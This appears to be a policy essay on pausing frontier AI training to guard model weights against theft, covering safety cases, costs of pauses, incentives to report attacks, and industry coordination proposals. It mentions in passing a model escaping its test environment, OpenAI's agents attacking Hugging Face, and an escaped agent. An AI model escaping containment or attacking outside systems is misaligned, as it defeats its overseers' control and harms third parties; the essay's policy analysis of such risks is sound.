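
A safety case can bring these conditions together. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to show that a system is safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a developer would also have to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

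In the worked case, the developer's main claim would be that the state group will not get the weights before training ends. It would have to support this with evidence that it has found every copy, that no intruder has reached the new site, that testers with skills comparable to the group's failed to break in, and that it would notice a theft early enough to stop it. A reviewer who doubts one of these claims knows which evidence to ask for, whereas a reviewer given only a list of controls would have to work out what the list was supposed to prove.

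OpenAI's September guidelines also reportedly require the company to start a plan to pause all affected training runs if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This requirement comes closer to NIST's halt rule than the published safety policies do, because a change in security can stop the work even if the model is no more dangerous than before.

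The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's later use. They also focus on models that misbehave. A safety case could show that a model won't escape its test environment but not address whether an employee could steal the weights, so a developer that relies on confidentiality needs a separate argument about theft.

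According to The Insider, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI had conceded in September that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The approved documents may therefore be considerably weaker than the name suggests.

### Why an open-ended pause tends to end when it becomes costly

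The drawbacks of a pause are much easier to see than its benefits. In the worked case, the company loses $4.8 million in computing every day and its researchers have less to do, while the benefit is a theft that doesn't happen. A state group also doesn't announce that it has given up, so on day 60 the developer may know little more about the threat than it did on day 10.

If nobody has set a condition for resuming, the main thing that has changed two months into a pause is how much money it has cost. Someone who wants to restart can also say that nothing has happened in that time. Even if the chance of an incident were 5 percent a month, two months would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. But the argument sounds persuasive in a meeting, and the person arguing for more delay has nothing new to offer. If there is a condition, staff who want to restart have a reason to work on meeting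 it instead of arguing about whether the pause is still worth it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* raised a similar doubt in August, calling the norm of pausing fragile and its ability to hold under commercial pressure the real test. The pauses of 2026 don't settle whether it can. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", without specifying how much. It restarted the run ten days later. It may well have obtained the evidence it wanted, but outsiders have no published standard for checking that decision.

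Conditions can also be too strict, and a company that finds them impossible to meet may drop them altogether. It should therefore commit beforehand to keeping the model offline, settling for a weaker one or abandoning the run if it can't meet them by a certain date. Training doesn't restart automatically when that date arrives.

### Is it practical to cut research off from the internet?

Isolation is among the most disruptive of these conditions because it changes how researchers work long after the pause ends. Its full cost is not public. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the 20 percent overhead of the monitoring that accompanies isolation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of the total, the overall overhead would be about 5 percent.

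Some people who know the work well doubt that isolation is practical. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose position the company had confirmed, complained on X in September that almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to disconnect its models. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the engineer explained that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which models train. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the gain in security would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

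OpenAI has since done much of what those commenters wanted. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using simulated websites and a large, indexed collection of stored web pages that it built for them. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced the change. So disconnecting the models was practical, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources, but it is still uncertain whether they will learn as well from stored pages as from the live internet.

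Adler objected to a more complete separation, closer to the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard. OpenAI has not said that its researchers now work inside its data centres, so presumably many still connect from elsewhere. Cutting off the models makes it harder to send stolen weights out through the machines that run them, but it leaves the researchers' connection open, and a thief with a researcher's password could try to use it.

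## Does pausing for security reduce risk if other developers continue?

Adler doubted that isolating data centres was worth the burden for a company acting alone, and the same doubt applies to any security pause. The developer that pauses bears the whole burden, while its competitors can keep going. Whether the public is safer as a result depends on how far ahead the developer is, how likely a theft is, and how the developer uses the pause.

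### The case for pausing alone

If a developer with weak security delays training a new model, thieves who breach its systems can steal only its older, less dangerous models, even if its competitors continue developing theirs.

A developer that keeps racing may also lose its lead if a competitor steals its model. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' security plans, makes this argument about models that greatly speed up AI research. Protecting such a model from theft gives the developer room to be careful, because if a competitor could steal it immediately, the developer couldn't give safety much priority without falling behind.

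Good security also takes longer to build than developers have in a race. AI Lab Watch, drawing on conversations with security specialists, thinks that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that companies' incentives discourage an investment of this size.

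But a developer can do much of this security work while it trains models. The argument supports a pause only if security and training compete for the same people and machines, or if, without a pause, the model would be ready before its security was.

Security and model development competed for staff at Anthropic. During its delay of at least six weeks, the company moved dozens of people from the teams that train and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Business Today. It also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal, since many of the issues may have been trivial. The staff moves are better evidence that Anthropic is using the delay at least partly for security.

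Anthropic first disclosed the delay on October 26, in the filing for its stock market listing, and gave the theft of weights and intellectual property as the reason (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). That was two weeks before it decided it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so the delay did not begin in response to that decision.

### The case against

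If a careful developer pauses and a careless one catches up, a thief can steal the same ability from the careless one, since thieves usually don't care which company an ability comes from. Anthropic withdrew its old pledge to pause partly because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Theft also becomes unnecessary once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, which may take only a few months.

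A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He thinks those companies then take more interest in the practice. He believes this works better for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

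Amodei says in a footnote that a company can have some of this effect without leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for first place. That's a fair point against a company that says it must lead, but it wouldn't apply to one so far behind that recruits and politicians stopped paying attention.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's October estimate that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A pause of the same length may also now set a developer back further. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the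 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would forgo as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have the year before.

### A short lead and a long lead

Invented figures can illustrate the two cases. Two developers have equally weak security, and each has a 3 percent chance per month of having its newest model stolen. The leader could have a new model today, or it could wait two months and use that time to cut its own chance of theft to 0.5 percent a month. Its competitor will have an equally capable model in either one month or nine.

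The table gives the chance that thieves get a model of this ability from either company within a year.

| What the leader does | One-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 50% | 37% |
| Pauses but doesn't improve its security | 47% | 33% |
| Pauses and improves its security | 32% | 13% |
| Pauses and improves its security, and the thieves turn to the competitor | 52% | 21% |

In the last row, the competitor's monthly chance of theft doubles to 6 percent because thieves who can no longer steal from the leader target the competitor instead. With a one-month lead, the pause does not reduce the risk, and it leaves the leader a month behind. With a nine-month lead, the pause still removes a large part of the risk, because the competitor has a model worth stealing for only three months of the year.

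A pause without security work hardly helps in either case. The benefit of security work also depends on how likely theft was to begin with. If the chance of theft started at 0.3 percent a month, even perfect security at the leader would lower the total risk by less than four percentage points, and the leader would still lose two months of its lead.

A pause can even help the leader in the race. Suppose the competitor is nine months behind and would receive anything stolen from the leader. If the leader continues, it has a 69 percent chance of still having its nine-month lead after a year, for an expected lead of about 6.2 months. If it pauses to improve its security, it has a 95 percent chance of keeping a seven-month lead, for an expected lead of about 6.7 months. If the lead is only one month, there is too little to protect, and pausing puts the leader behind.

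*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only about 15 percent of a nine-month one, so a US company could pause that long and stay ahead of Chinese developers. The risk of theft depends more on the nearest competitor, because a spy who can't get into Anthropic may try OpenAI. A pause by one American company therefore does the most good if its American competitors are already well protected. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, and AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily prove its own security level even if it wants to.

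### What the rule rewards

A developer that must adjust or halt once it is "made aware" of an increased risk can avoid halting by not looking for evidence of one. Theft would hurt its business, which gives it some reason to look, but often not enough. Suppose that a thorough search for intruders has a 10 percent chance of finding something that forces a two-week halt, and lowers the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points. At the $67 million estimated earlier for idle chips, the search costs the company $6.7 million on average. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the search saves it only $4 million on average, so it is better off not searching. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to the public, the search saves the company and the public $24 million on average, so it is well worth making.

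One remedy is a duty to test and report. Amodei wants a law that requires testing by government agencies or organizations they license, along with risk assessments. MIRI asked NIST to make developers' documentation public by default, and to have developers share material that is too dangerous to publish with regulators, auditors and perhaps other developers. Such a duty would make it an offence not to look for risks, but a company could still search half-heartedly. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

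Embedded evaluators are more promising. They are outsiders, such as METR's staff, who have lasting access to a company much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses at OpenAI in their trial review, which suggests that outsiders notice things a company misses. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Some limits are sensible, since an evaluator who could copy the weights would be another possible insider threat, and evaluators can check security logs and approvals without that ability.

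Evaluators would also be more effective under NIST's 2024 procedure than under the 2025 wording, because the 2024 procedure would require a developer to stop if it couldn't show them adequate security.

#### Punishing the company that reports

A company that reports an attack may have to halt, answer to senators and explain itself to customers, while one that keeps quiet avoids this. Amodei also wants existing liability law to stay in force, so that AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability gives companies a good reason to be careful, but a frank report of a break-in could be useful evidence for someone suing the company.

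Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei publicized the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. Anthropic had also said that no incident caused the delay. Investors might react very differently to a company that announced a theft.

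The Center for Data Innovation asked NIST for a mechanism for reporting misuse after a model's release, which would not cover an attempted theft during training. A reporting duty that covered attempts would probably work best if companies reported confidentially to a government agency and faced a much heavier penalty for hiding an attack than for suffering one. The agency could then warn other developers about the same attacker. Companies may be reluctant to warn each other directly, since describing their own weaknesses could help both rivals and thieves.

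#### Faking an attack

If phishing alone could trigger a halt, a competitor could fake an attempted theft to make a developer stop work. To help identify the source, the developer can ask other developers whether they received the same emails and ask an intelligence agency whether it recognizes the sender. These checks won't always identify who is responsible, because a capable state can imitate a criminal gang.

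A better defence is to pause only for evidence that is hard to fake. If the rule requires signs of an intruder near the weights, a competitor can trigger it only by breaking in, which is a real threat. The drawback is that the developer acts later.

A company could also fake a pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model or will see when training starts. The company's products also kept coming out on schedule. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in an investor filing carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could confirm both dates without revealing anything about the model.

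### Proposals to pause together

If every developer stops at once, nobody falls behind and thieves can't steal a competitor's newer model instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this is difficult. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading AI companies work out a coordinated way to pause, writing that "it would be good for the world to have the option" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026)). Within days, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo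 and his co-author Larsen recommended a deal between all the major world powers to spread the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. The text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the time gained by slowing down could be used to develop security measures, among other things, and that companies and countries face intense pressure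 not to slow down alone.

This request was modest, and Altman backed it. He said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Tools for checking compliance are still useful to have before anyone agrees to use them, because no company will honour a pause if it can't tell whether the others are.

#### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that pausing would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

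Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company hosts embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because they would let companies check each other's promises. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel.

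Anthropic's co-founder defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming it, not as halting training. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants stronger protection against model theft alongside his existing proposals on chips and distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

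This plan depends heavily on protection against theft. If American companies slow down together but a Chinese agency can copy their models, their lead shrinks even if no Chinese company catches up through its own research. But AI Lab Watch thinks that SL5 would slow a developer so much that companies will adopt it only together. Coordination and strong security therefore depend on each other. A group of companies could get around this by making better security the first reason they agree to slow down.

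Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities does not prevent theft, because thieves can steal unreleased models.

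Others thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic days before the essay appeared, had said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the proposal to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when it would be sensible to stop.

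The US and Chinese governments, which would matter most, were unreceptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The US did move a little on verification. Amodei says that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The US and China have also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which might help with an escaped agent but would be poorly suited to reporting a theft by Chinese intelligence.

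#### Since October

Anthropic's October filing suggested that the company was unlikely to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if the whole industry did. The delay Anthropic had already begun shows that it will do slightly more than that on its own.

On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the company's proposed common thresholds partly on a measure of progress called perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OpenAI published its own figures, although this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)).

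Developers need to measure a common limit in the same way, and they don't yet do so for this one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, the pieces in which models read text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The error per token is 1.0 for the first and about 0.77 for the second, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring error per character on the same text. The limit would still not address security, because Pachocki's condition for passing it concerns monitoring a model's behaviour.

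In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposes letting regulators stop the training of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This comes closer to a security rule for everyone. It would largely extend NIST's condition to every American developer, with a regulator to enforce it. He still calls a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger, and this objection weaker, than Amodei does. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody.

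Amodei also asked lawmakers to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities. Six waits would add only 84 days. Waiting also doesn't in itself protect the model's weights, although Anthropic may use the model for security work in the meantime.

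Congress may have become more interested in such rules. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Trump still opposes broad restrictions, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
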